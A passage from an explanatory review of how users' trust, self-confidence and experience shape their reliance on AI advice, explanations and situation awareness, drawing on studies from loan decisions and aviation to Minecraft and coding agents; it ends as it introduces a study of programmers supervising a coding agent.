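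Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant who could run three controllers by hand or leave them on automatic. The study tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence and their use of automatic control. A statistical model based on the two ratings and each operator's general bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, depending on the controller.

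These figures include the individual biases, which by themselves could account for much of the variation in what operators do, so trust and self-confidence may not explain most of it. Models of this type also use earlier behaviour to predict later behaviour, so some of their predictive power comes from people's tendency to carry on as before.

Trust alone is a poor predictor of how much people use a system. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, combined earlier results and found an average correlation of 0.15 between people's trust in a system and how much they used or followed it. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

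Patton then ran an experiment with about 150 students, who matched barcodes while watching for delivery trucks that were full and ready to leave. An automatic alert signalled when to send a truck off, but was wrong about two trucks in 15. After trying the job with and without the alert, students chose whether to turn it on, once for an easy version of the job and once for a hard one. Those who never turned it on trusted it less than the others did, but those who turned it on twice trusted it no more than those who turned it on once. The more often students turned on the alert, the less self-confident they were, and the less their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the alert.

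These results support Lee and Moray's account, but students gave their ratings after each choice, so someone who had just turned the alert off might have reported high self-confidence to justify the decision. The difference between trust and self-confidence also can't fully explain their choices. On average, students rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on a ten-point scale, yet more than half turned the alert on. Those who had first done the job by hand used the alert more often than those who had started with it, although this difference in ratings was the same in both groups.

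The students' self-confidence was not a good guide to their performance either. They sent off 63% of trucks on time in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, and their barcode matching fell from 93% correct to 81%, but their self-confidence at sending off trucks barely changed.

Lee and Moray's account can explain how people can trust an adviser more but follow it less. Suppose three loan officers each rate their trust in a system and their self-confidence from 1 to 10. Suppose also that the chance that each follows a recommendation they disagree with is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(trust − self-confidence)).

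| Officer | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Chance of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to lending | 4 | 3 | +1 | 73% |
| Some familiarity | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Very familiar | 6 | 7 | −1 | 27% |

Trust in the system rises by two points from the first officer to the last, which alone would increase use. But self-confidence rises by four points, so use falls.

In the 2019 game, players who claimed more familiarity reported more trust in the Dining Guru but followed its advice less. We would expect this if they exceeded other players in self-confidence by more than they did in trust. The experimenters never measured self-confidence, so the result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

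### Were the players just being polite?

Schaffer and colleagues also suggested that players who claimed familiarity overstated their trust to be polite. Players could lose points by following the Guru's advice, but not by agreeing that it was reliable. If they did overstate their trust, the players who claimed familiarity may never have trusted the Guru more than others did.

Politeness could explain the high trust ratings but not the low adherence, because being polite about an adviser doesn't give someone a particular reason to ignore it. The low adherence would need another explanation, such as self-confidence, private distrust or inattention. If politeness did raise the ratings, players who claimed familiarity must also have been politer than the rest, which may reflect a general tendency to agree with statements.

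One of Logg and colleagues' experiments avoids much of this problem by making people's choices affect their pay. They asked 403 people to estimate how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making an estimate, some chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's answer or another participant's, and 88% chose the algorithm. Others chose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and only 66% chose the algorithm.

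Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on the researchers' scale), but people were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's (2.86 and 2.53). So people can hold the same opinion of a system and still choose it less often when the alternative is their own judgement. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because choosing the worse answer would have cost them money. Self-confidence reduced use of the algorithm, but most people still preferred it to their own estimates.

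People's stated views of advisers can also differ from their behavior for reasons other than politeness. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* that people preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences didn't predict whether or how they used the advice. A direct test of the two accounts of the 2019 game would measure players' self-confidence before they play and measure their trust by asking them to bet on the Guru.

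### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

Schaffer and colleagues partly attributed the behaviour of players who claimed familiarity to the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with others. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter did better than only 12% of students but estimated that they had done better than about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill do not know enough to see that they lack it.

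Critics point out that the same pattern can appear even if everyone is equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose people's estimates depend only slightly on their real rank:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (real percentile − 50)

The lowest quarter, whose average rank is the 12.5th percentile, will put themselves at 57.5 and overestimate by 45 points. The highest quarter, at 87.5, will put themselves at 72.5 and underestimate by 15. The same formula produces both errors, so the lowest quarter have no special inability to judge themselves. The pattern arises because most people think they are above average and people's estimates follow their real ability only weakly. Luck on the test adds to it, because the lowest scorers include people who had a bad day and whose self-ratings are more accurate than their scores suggest.

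Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for patterns that this explanation can't account for. If less able people have less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered around the general trend, or the trend should bend at the low end. The researchers found neither pattern among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and then took a reasoning test.

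Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) reached a different conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning-Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*. They repeated the grammar and logic tests with far more people and compared mathematical models of how people judge their own scores. The results best fitted a model in which low scorers were worse at telling whether each answer was right. So Kruger and Dunning's explanation may be partly correct for some skills, even if their famous graph greatly exaggerates the effect.

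Most of the argument about self-confident users holds even if the critics are right. People in the experiments by Yaniv and by See and colleagues gave good advice too little weight, whatever the reason for their self-confidence. Lee and Moray's account also depends only on how self-confident users are, not on why. A loan officer whose ability is in the lowest quarter but who believes she is above average will override the system too often, even if her best colleagues are no better at judging their own ability.

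Without the idea that ignorance itself produces confidence, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect explanations to have the least effect on the least competent users. The 2019 result never fitted this idea well. In Kruger and Dunning's experiments, low scorers overrated themselves but generally didn't rate themselves above high scorers, whereas in the 2019 game, players who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test. Neither the Dunning-Kruger effect nor the statistical explanation for it predicts this negative correlation, so it must have another cause, such as careless answers to the questionnaire.

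### Self-confidence and language models

Self-confident users may pay less attention to a system, but a survey of office workers suggests that they think more critically about what it produces. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT. Workers who were more confident in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking, while those who were more confident in the AI's ability reported less.

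This fits the distinction between trust and self-confidence, which also had opposite relationships with system use in Patton's experiment. It also suggests that self-confidence can make people examine a system's output more closely, perhaps because they know what to look for. But people can examine the output without reading an explanation of it. A self-confident lawyer might check an AI-drafted contract line by line against her own knowledge and skip the AI's explanation of why it wrote each clause.

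The survey is weak evidence about what workers did. Workers chose and recalled the examples themselves, and judged whether they had thought critically. People who think highly of their own skills may also think highly of their own diligence, which would produce the positive relationship even if they checked no more than anyone else. Each person gave about three examples, so the 936 examples are not independent. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, the results can't show whether trust reduced critical thinking or whether people who disliked checking came to trust the AI.

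When people work with a language model, their self-confidence may also partly reflect trust in the model. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. The participants overestimated their scores by about four points, and the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. Because they had produced their answers with the AI, their confidence could have come from trust in it as much as from confidence in their own ability. An officer who says she is sure of her decisions after a year with a system might therefore be more likely to override it, or she might just have become used to agreeing with it.

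## Whether the effect of explanations fades with repeated use

A loan officer might read every explanation in her first month with a system and ignore them all a year later. The 2019 game can't show whether people change this way, because players rated their familiarity only once.

### What it takes to measure a change

Suppose a bank finds that its long-serving officers change their decisions less often than new officers do after reading an explanation. This difference could arise even if no officer's response to explanations changed over time, because persuadable officers might be more likely to leave. Imagine 100 recruits. Half are persuadable and change their minds after an explanation in 40% of their disagreements with the system, while the stubborn half do so in 10%. The average is 25%. If 40 of the persuadable officers and 10 of the stubborn ones leave over the next ten years, the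 average among the 50 who remain is 16%.

The bank could avoid this problem by following the same officers over time, but it would also need to give them similar cases and advice at the start and the end, and to include some officers who see recommendations without explanations. Suppose officers with explanations accept 70% of recommendations in the first month and 60% in the twelfth.

| Recommendations accepted | First month | Twelfth month |
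|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 70% | 60% |
| Without explanations, possibility A | 60% | 50% |
| Without explanations, possibility B | 60% | 60% |

Under possibility A, officers have become less willing to follow the system, but explanations still add 10 percentage points. Under possibility B, the explanations have lost their effect. A bank that gave everyone explanations would see only the first row and couldn't tell which had happened.

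### Eight financial decisions

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) followed the same people through eight personal finance decisions. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Each question had four or five options, two of which were good. For example, a 30-year-old with $20,000 in a retirement account could sensibly choose either a mix of stock and bond funds or a fund that adjusts its investments with age.

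Participants chose an option, rated their confidence in it, read a message from an AI adviser and could then change their choice. The messages usually contained 150 to 250 words of financial reasoning. The advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The AI advised 213 participants on all eight decisions. The other 242 received advice on six decisions and saw only "No advice available" on two of the decisions from the third to the sixth. The researchers told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random.

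On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended an option other than the participant's first choice. The researchers compared the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest with everyone else. The table shows how often each group switched to the recommended option.

| | Constant advice | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

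Selective advice had a significantly more positive effect on people with high perceived expertise than on the others (p = 0.016). The small drop among the others was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy before seeing advice didn't predict how they responded to selective advice, so the difference seems to depend on how skilled they think they are.

Refusing the advice often did no harm. In the group with high perceived expertise and constant advice, 65% of first choices on the last two decisions were already good, and in those cases the AI was suggesting the other good option. But this group also rejected advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Only 78% of their final answers were good, compared with 90% for everyone else who had constant advice, even though the others' first choices were slightly worse.

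### Did acceptance really decline?

The results for the last two decisions compare different people at the end of a session. To look for change over the session, Wolczynski and colleagues compared earlier and later decisions. They included only cases where the participant's first choice was wrong, because at the start the AI disagreed only with wrong choices. Among people with high perceived expertise, acceptance fell from 56.7% in earlier decisions to 41.4% in later ones with constant advice, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% with selective advice.

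The evidence for a decline is weak. The reported percentages and sample sizes imply that people with constant advice accepted 17 of 30 earlier recommendations and 24 of 58 later ones, a drop that was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.082). The difference between the trends with constant and selective advice could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13, estimated from the reported standard errors). A broader test was significant (p = 0.022), but it included the other participants, whose acceptance seems to have risen.

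The earlier and later decisions also weren't comparable. The first six came from one set of scenarios and the last two from another, and everyone saw the sets in that order. The later scenarios were harder. Across all participants, good first choices fell from about 75% on the first two decisions to 62% on the last two. Roughly two-thirds of the 58 later recommendations were about these harder scenarios. The change of scenarios can't fully explain the fall in acceptance from 56.7% to 41.4%, since people with selective advice faced the same scenarios and didn't accept advice less often. But it means the fall doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

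The constant adviser also disagreed with participants more often, about three times in the first six decisions compared with about once for the selective adviser. On two of the middle decisions, the constant adviser recommended an alternative whatever the participant had chosen, so someone who had already chosen well had to read an argument for a change that couldn't help.

Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether these disagreements made people less willing to accept later advice. Among people with high perceived expertise and constant advice, those who had met more disagreements didn't accept less. But everyone with constant advice got the two extra disagreements, so the number of disagreements varied only with how many mistakes people had made on the other decisions. The check therefore can't show whether the extra disagreements reduced acceptance for everyone.

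Growing self-confidence doesn't explain the decline either. Among people with high perceived expertise and constant advice, self-rated confidence in their initial choices fell from 76 out of 100 on the first two decisions to 70 on the last two. They may still have become less receptive to advice.

The researchers instead attribute the decline to mental effort. People who trust their own judgement have to weigh it against every recommendation, which may gradually make them less willing to consider the advice. People with high perceived expertise reported less effort with selective advice than with constant advice (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the others reported the same effort with both.

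Lower effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase in acceptance. The researchers found that selective advice had almost no remaining effect once they accounted for effort, but their model assumed this effect was the same for everyone. A rise among people with high perceived expertise and a fall among the others could have cancelled each other out. Participants also rated their effort after making all their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect how often they had mentally argued with the AI.

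Most importantly, every recommendation came with written reasons, so even a clear decline would show only that people had become less willing to accept explained advice. They might have rejected recommendations without reasons even more often, in which case the reasons would still have had an effect.

### Quiz players who could see the results

Experienced quiz players seem to have become better at using AI advice over time. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 players formed nine teams and played 24 games of Quizbowl, the trivia game used in Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment. In the bonus rounds, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave its final answer. Unlike the participants in the finance experiment, the players could learn from the results which systems were reliable.

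When the two systems disagreed and one was right, teams initially chose the right one 27.1% of the time, which eventually rose to 75.0%. Inaccuracies fell from 28% to 18%. According to an appendix, trust improved by 10% between the first and seventh rounds, although the paper's limitations section describes learning over only four rounds.

It is unclear how much the explanations contributed. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted why teams chose their new answers when they revised. When the AI systems had not agreed on an answer, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75.2% of cases and on an explanation in 9.8%. Teams also learned which systems to trust, and one player's advice was to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". A player who knows which system is usually right can choose better without reading either explanation.

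The later games also involved different teams and questions. Each game had its own theme, and weaker teams had dropped out before the final knockout rounds. Teams chose their AI teammates and could pick better ones as they learned more about them. These changes could have improved the results even if no player became a better judge of advice. Gor and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so they can't tell whether explanations became more or less influential.

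Still, the players' behavior shows that experience doesn't have to make skilled people ignore an AI system. In another part of the game, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it answering for them, and they muted it less often when it had recently been accurate. The participants in the finance experiment weren't shown whether the advice had been right, so they had no way to find out that it was always sound.

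### Repeated alerts

Doctors have much longer experience with automated advice, in the form of alerts about drug interactions and reminders about vaccines or tests. They override most of these alerts, and many researchers blame "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that this term covers two ideas. One is overload, where clinicians get so many alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

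Ancker and colleagues examined almost 1.3 million reminders received by 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

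These two results mostly compare clinicians with one another. Those who got more reminders may have had sicker patients or less time, though the researchers adjusted for some differences in patients' health and in workload. To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month they were introduced, using data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance did not decline over time.

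By contrast, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. One guess is that a vaccine reminder may remain useful because it concerns a new patient each time, whereas a doctor who has decided not to recruit for a trial has little reason to reconsider. The difference between the two cases suggests that repetition alone doesn't determine whether people stop responding.

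Unlike explanations, alerts can be accepted or dismissed without clinicians learning why the system produced them, but explanations can also become repetitive. After seeing forty bar charts in which missed payments have the longest bar, a loan officer knows that the system gives them great weight. She may stop reading such charts without losing anything, and still benefit from one that shows something unusual. The average effect of explanations across all her cases would then fall, even if it stayed the same in the cases where she learned something new from them.

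Dismissals caused by poor timing can also look like fatigue. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians often described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. They could be just as likely to dismiss such an alert the first time they saw it as after months of use.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

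More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's language model Claude writes and runs code for a user. At the time of the study, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could give it general permission to act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave this general permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

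More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with about 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for those with much more experience. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the increase may occur because users who no longer approve each action can stop a bad one only by interrupting.

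These figures also don't come from a fixed group of people. Users who disliked the program probably left long before their 750th session. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the program act alone from the start.

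They may also have known more about their work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated how expert users seemed to be at their tasks in about 400,000 sessions. Each instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Sessions with experts were also more likely to succeed. Users who seemed to know more about the task thus handed over more work, in contrast to the reluctance of the skilled analysts and forecasters in earlier sections. But delegating a programming job differs from accepting someone else's answer to a question, and these data also compare sessions rather than the same users over time.

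Approving an action is also different from reading an explanation. A user might approve everything without looking and then carefully read Claude's account of what it did. Approval can become careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which people caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many permission requests. But the rise in interruptions suggests that experience can also change when people pay attention. An experienced loan officer might similarly open fewer explanations, but open them in the cases that most need them.

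### How confidence can grow without knowledge

Experience is not always a good reason to rely less on explanations, because loan officers can become more confident without becoming more knowledgeable when they rarely learn how their decisions turned out. An officer never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, and she may wait years to find out whether one she approved will. Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors and financial advisers often have the same problem.

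Even the feedback she does get can mislead her. Suppose that over several years she approves 50 applicants whom the system recommended refusing, and 35 of them repay. She seems to have been right 70% of the time. But if the bank earns $1,500 on each good loan and loses $6,000 on each default, it earned $52,500 on the 35 good loans and lost $90,000 on the 15 defaults, a net loss of $37,500. Yet she remembers more than twice as many successes as failures. If this makes her more confident, she may give less weight to the system's reasons when she should give them more.

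Long use of a system can also prevent people from gaining skill or cause them to lose it. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, distinguish between professionals whose knowledge fades from disuse and newcomers who never develop it because the system does the work. Both groups may have years of experience and feel that they know the job, but be less able to judge it for themselves than they think.

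Much of the evidence comes from auditors, who check companies' accounts. Arnold and colleagues describe a study by Dowling and colleagues (2008) in which auditors with about six years' experience had to identify a client's business risks without a system. Auditors from firms whose systems tightly controlled their work did much worse than those from firms with less restrictive systems. Stuart and Prawitt (2012) made a similar comparison of two firms and found no difference on simple tasks, but auditors from the more controlled firm did worse on complex ones.

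These comparisons between firms don't show that any auditor lost a skill, because firms with restrictive systems may hire different people or give them simpler work. An experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008) is more direct evidence that newcomers may fail to learn. Novices who completed a learning task with a computer system did better than others while they had it, but significantly worse after the experimenters took it away. Arnold and colleagues don't mention the auditors' self-confidence when they describe any of these results, so the idea that confidence grows while skill declines is still an inference.

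Explanations might help prevent the loss of skill. In a three-day training by Arnold and colleagues, 67 new accounting professionals each worked through six simulated client cases with a computer system. Some saw explanations automatically, while others had to ask for them. The explanations became more advanced as the trainees gained experience. Those who did not have to ask came to organise their knowledge more as experts do, and so did those whose screens grouped information as experts do.

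If explanations teach people in this way, their effect on decisions may fade because people have learned from them. A trainee who has learned how missed payments, income and debt fit together will need the explanations less in her second year. To distinguish her from a colleague who has merely stopped reading them, the bank could have both judge some files without the system.

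## How confidence and explanations affect situation awareness

In the 2019 game, explanations were associated with lower situation awareness among the players who reported the most familiarity. A loan officer with poor situation awareness can still make good decisions for months, as long as the system works well. Her situation awareness matters most when the system makes a mistake that she has to notice. Much of the research on this problem comes from aviation, where pilots supervise automation that is nearly always right.

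### Three levels of awareness

In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. According to slides from SA Technologies (2000), engineer Mica Endsley's company, the crew may have caused the crash by setting a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At that angle and a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft descends only about 850 feet per minute.

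Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, and a pilot in that cockpit would have needed all of them:

- Perception (Level 1): the pilot reads that the aircraft is losing 3,300 feet per minute.
- Comprehension (Level 2): the pilot realises that this is about four times too fast for the approach, so the setting must be wrong.
- Projection (Level 3): the pilot foresees that an aircraft 3,300 feet above the ground will hit it in one minute, not in almost four.

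A pilot who never looks at the descent rate can't reach the other two levels of situation awareness. Even a pilot who reads the rate correctly may not realise that anything is wrong with it.

The usual test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Experimenters freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the screen and ask factual questions about the situation. According to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, they freeze it because people who answer afterwards forget, reconstruct what happened and overgeneralise. Random timing also makes it harder to prepare. If the experimenters froze a simulated version of the descent, one pilot's answers might look like this:

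| Level | Question | Correct answer | Pilot's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How fast is the aircraft descending? | 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is that right for this approach? | No, much too fast | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | How long until it reaches the ground? | One minute | About four minutes | 0 |

Suppose that over ten freezes the pilot gets nine perception questions right, five comprehension questions and three projection questions. An overall score of 57% would not show that the pilot sees nearly everything but understands about half of it.

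People may not be able to report their own situation awareness accurately. SA Technologies lists a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley on the divergence between objective and subjective situation awareness. If a loan officer says she is on top of her files, she is reporting how aware she feels, and the bank would still have to ask her what is in the files to test her awareness.

### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

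Questions about the situation can concern the task or the AI system. In a cockpit the two overlap, because the automation's settings determine where the aircraft goes. In lending, someone can know a lot about one and little about the other. A loan officer may know how much weight the system gives to missed payments but not notice that five of this month's applicants work at a factory that is about to close. Her colleague may know about the factory but not understand how the system works.

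An explanation of a prediction is mainly information about the AI, so it could improve an officer's understanding of the system while distracting her from the applicants. This may have happened in the 2019 game. The bar chart improved players' understanding of the Dining Guru, but the players most familiar with the game did worse with the chart on the awareness test, which had no questions about the Guru. Researchers who tested only one of these kinds of knowledge could have concluded that explanations simply help or simply harm.

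### How reliance reduces awareness

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens when a person has to take over from a failed automated system. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness operators lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

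Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to take in the roads, distances and obstacles to plan a route themselves, but to approve a computer's route they only have to decide that it looks reasonable, which they can do without taking in much of that information.

This cause doesn't require confidence, because an operator who distrusts the computer but only watches it may also lose track of the situation. Changing what the operator does might therefore help more than changing how much they trust the system. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes one such change, an intermediate level of automation in which the person and the machine share the work. Players with the manual Guru had higher awareness, which may fit this idea.

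Complacency is more closely tied to confidence in the system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it and found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes findings that complacency also depends on how much the system's reliability varies, and that handing control back to the operator from time to time can prevent it.

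The finding about experts matters for professionals because it distinguishes being able to spot an error from looking for one. A senior officer may recognise a forged payslip faster than anyone else in the bank, but she will miss the forgery if she doesn't open the payslip.

Checking fewer files can also reduce an officer's awareness much more than it appears to. Suppose five of her 200 files this month mention the factory, and she needs to see at least two of them to suspect a pattern. If she reads every file, she sees all five. If she reads a random half, she still has an 81% chance of seeing at least two. If a long run of good recommendations leads her to read only one file in ten, the chance falls to 8%. She will then usually miss anything that shows up only across files, though she might expect to know about a tenth of what is going on.

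### When checking less is reasonable

Someone who checks a reliable system less may simply be using time well. Checking has costs, and the benefit shrinks as errors become rarer.

Take the bank that earns $1,500 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a default, and consider only the applicants whom the system recommends approving. Suppose the officer needs ten minutes to check a file, which costs $10. Her check catches half of the applicants who would default, but it also leads her to refuse 2% of those who would have repaid. If *p* is the share of recommended applicants who would default, the average gain from checking a file is

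0.5 × $6,000 × *p* − 0.02 × $1,500 × (1 − *p*) − $10

| Recommended applicants who would default | Saved on defaults | Lost on good applicants refused | Cost of time | Net gain per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150.00 | $28.50 | $10.00 | $111.50 |
| 2% | $60.00 | $29.40 | $10.00 | $20.60 |
| 1% | $30.00 | $29.70 | $10.00 | −$9.70 |
| 0.5% | $15.00 | $29.85 | $10.00 | −$24.85 |

The officer should stop checking routinely once the rate falls below about 1.3%. At 1%, most of the harm from checking comes from her own mistakes, because there are 99 good applicants she could wrongly refuse for every bad one she might catch. An officer who never refused a good applicant by mistake would gain from checking until the rate fell to about 0.33%. People who are better at checking should therefore keep doing it at lower rates, and an amount of checking that is sensible for a trainee can be too little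 for an expert.

This is why the definition of complacency refers to the system's real error rate. An experiment that shows people checking less after a run of successes hasn't shown complacency unless it also shows that they should have checked more. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard for how much people should check in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. Its model assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculates the best one. A comparison of the model with earlier data showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

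In that model, the best way to monitor was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability is the most important number in the lending example. The two results don't contradict each other because the costs differ, but more reliable automation doesn't always justify less checking.

The officer's defence has two gaps. First, she has to know the error rate, and if she stops checking files she loses one of her few ways of learning that it has changed. If the factory closes and the rate rises from 1% to 5%, each unchecked file costs the bank $111.50 on average, and she may not see the resulting defaults for a year. Second, the calculation counts a check as useful only for the file being checked, but reading files is also how she learns about the factory. She could be right to skip each individual file and still end up with a poor grasp of what is happening to borrowers in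 her town.

### Explanations that compete for attention

Explanations can also cause users to lose awareness, because they are one more thing to read. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argue that people have to build their awareness continually, which takes mental effort they also need for the task. Pilots at the time were responsible for information on up to 400 gauges and indicators.

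Other researchers expect explanations to help. According to slides from a talk hosted by NASA, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce those problems by supporting situation awareness. A display that saves people from working out what a machine is doing could free more attention than it takes.

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues tested explanations in Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build with them. A person and a simulated robot had to put up an 89-part house as quickly as possible. The robot chopped wood, mined stone, made tools and planks, and left its spare materials in a shared chest. Only the person could build. They couldn't talk to each other, but a small window showed the person the robot's view of the world.

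The robot first guessed what the person was doing, then chose its next job. It made each of these decisions with a small decision tree, in which two yes-or-no questions led to one of four results. Players saw one of three displays:

- no explanation
- a status phrase that gave the result, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the whole decision tree, with the current path highlighted

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing it. They saw about ten minutes of it with each display, and the experimenters stopped the game every two minutes for a SAGAT test with three multiple-choice questions at each level.

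| | Status phrase, compared with no explanation | Decision tree, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | No significant gain reported | Higher (p < 0.05) |

This is good evidence that explanations can raise awareness, but mostly awareness of the AI. The comprehension questions were about what the robot could do and which facts it considered, and the projection questions were about what it would do next or what would have to change for it to act differently. A decision tree shows the answers to many of these questions, so viewers who had just studied one should do well. But explanations made no detectable difference on the perception questions, which covered what the person and the robot were doing at that moment.

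The viewers also didn't have to build a house, so they could give the explanations as much attention as they liked. The experiment therefore shows what people can learn from an explanation when reading it doesn't take attention away from another task.

The second experiment added the competing task. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, first built the house alone and then three times with the robot, using each display once, in random order. Paleja and colleagues told them they were working with three different robots, although all three ran the same program. The main measure was how long each house took to build.

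The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished sooner with status phrases than with either decision trees or no explanation. Decision trees gave them no significant benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without them.

The finding that explanations help novices and hurt experts needs some qualification. Only the simplest explanation helped the novices, and they weren't true beginners, who might have gained more or less. The experts' loss is statistically fragile, because the test combined both kinds of explanation and its reported result (t = 2.09 with 33 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.04. Still, each player built both with and without explanations, so differences in skill between players can't account for the change. The effects in the two groups were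 also in opposite directions, which is more persuasive than a significant effect in one group and none in the other.

The researchers didn't measure situation awareness while people were building. They sensibly kept the tests separate, because freezing a game can itself disrupt performance. The explanations slowed experts down, but nobody tested whether experts also lost track of anything as they built. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the information wasn't worth the effort of attending to it, since experts may already have had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do. Consistent with this, experts were faster when the design left out the robot's guess about what they were doing and displayed only its own decisions.

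The players' ratings give less support to the idea that decision trees overloaded the novices or distracted the experts. Reported workload did not differ significantly between displays, although a single questionnaire after each house could easily miss brief distractions. The experts may instead have slowed down for a better reason, such as trying to coordinate with the robot when they would otherwise have ignored it.

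The experiment shows that people can understand an AI better without working better with it. Decision trees gave viewers the best scores but did not make builders faster. Novices could see from a status phrase what the robot was fetching. They could use this information immediately, and would otherwise have had to work it out from the robot's window. Knowing why the robot had chosen birch was perhaps less useful to someone who needed planks.

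Players nevertheless rated the robot that displayed its decision tree as more intelligent than the robot without explanations, and they also trusted it more when the display covered only the robot's own decisions. An explanation could therefore reduce awareness first by taking attention from the task and later by making people trust the system enough to monitor it less. The second effect is a guess, because each player built only three houses with a robot that always cooperated, which left little chance for complacency to develop or do harm.

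### Programmers who supervise a coding agent

People who use AI agents now have much the same job as Endsley and Kiris's operators. The agent does the work, and the person has to notice when it goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers who supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks.

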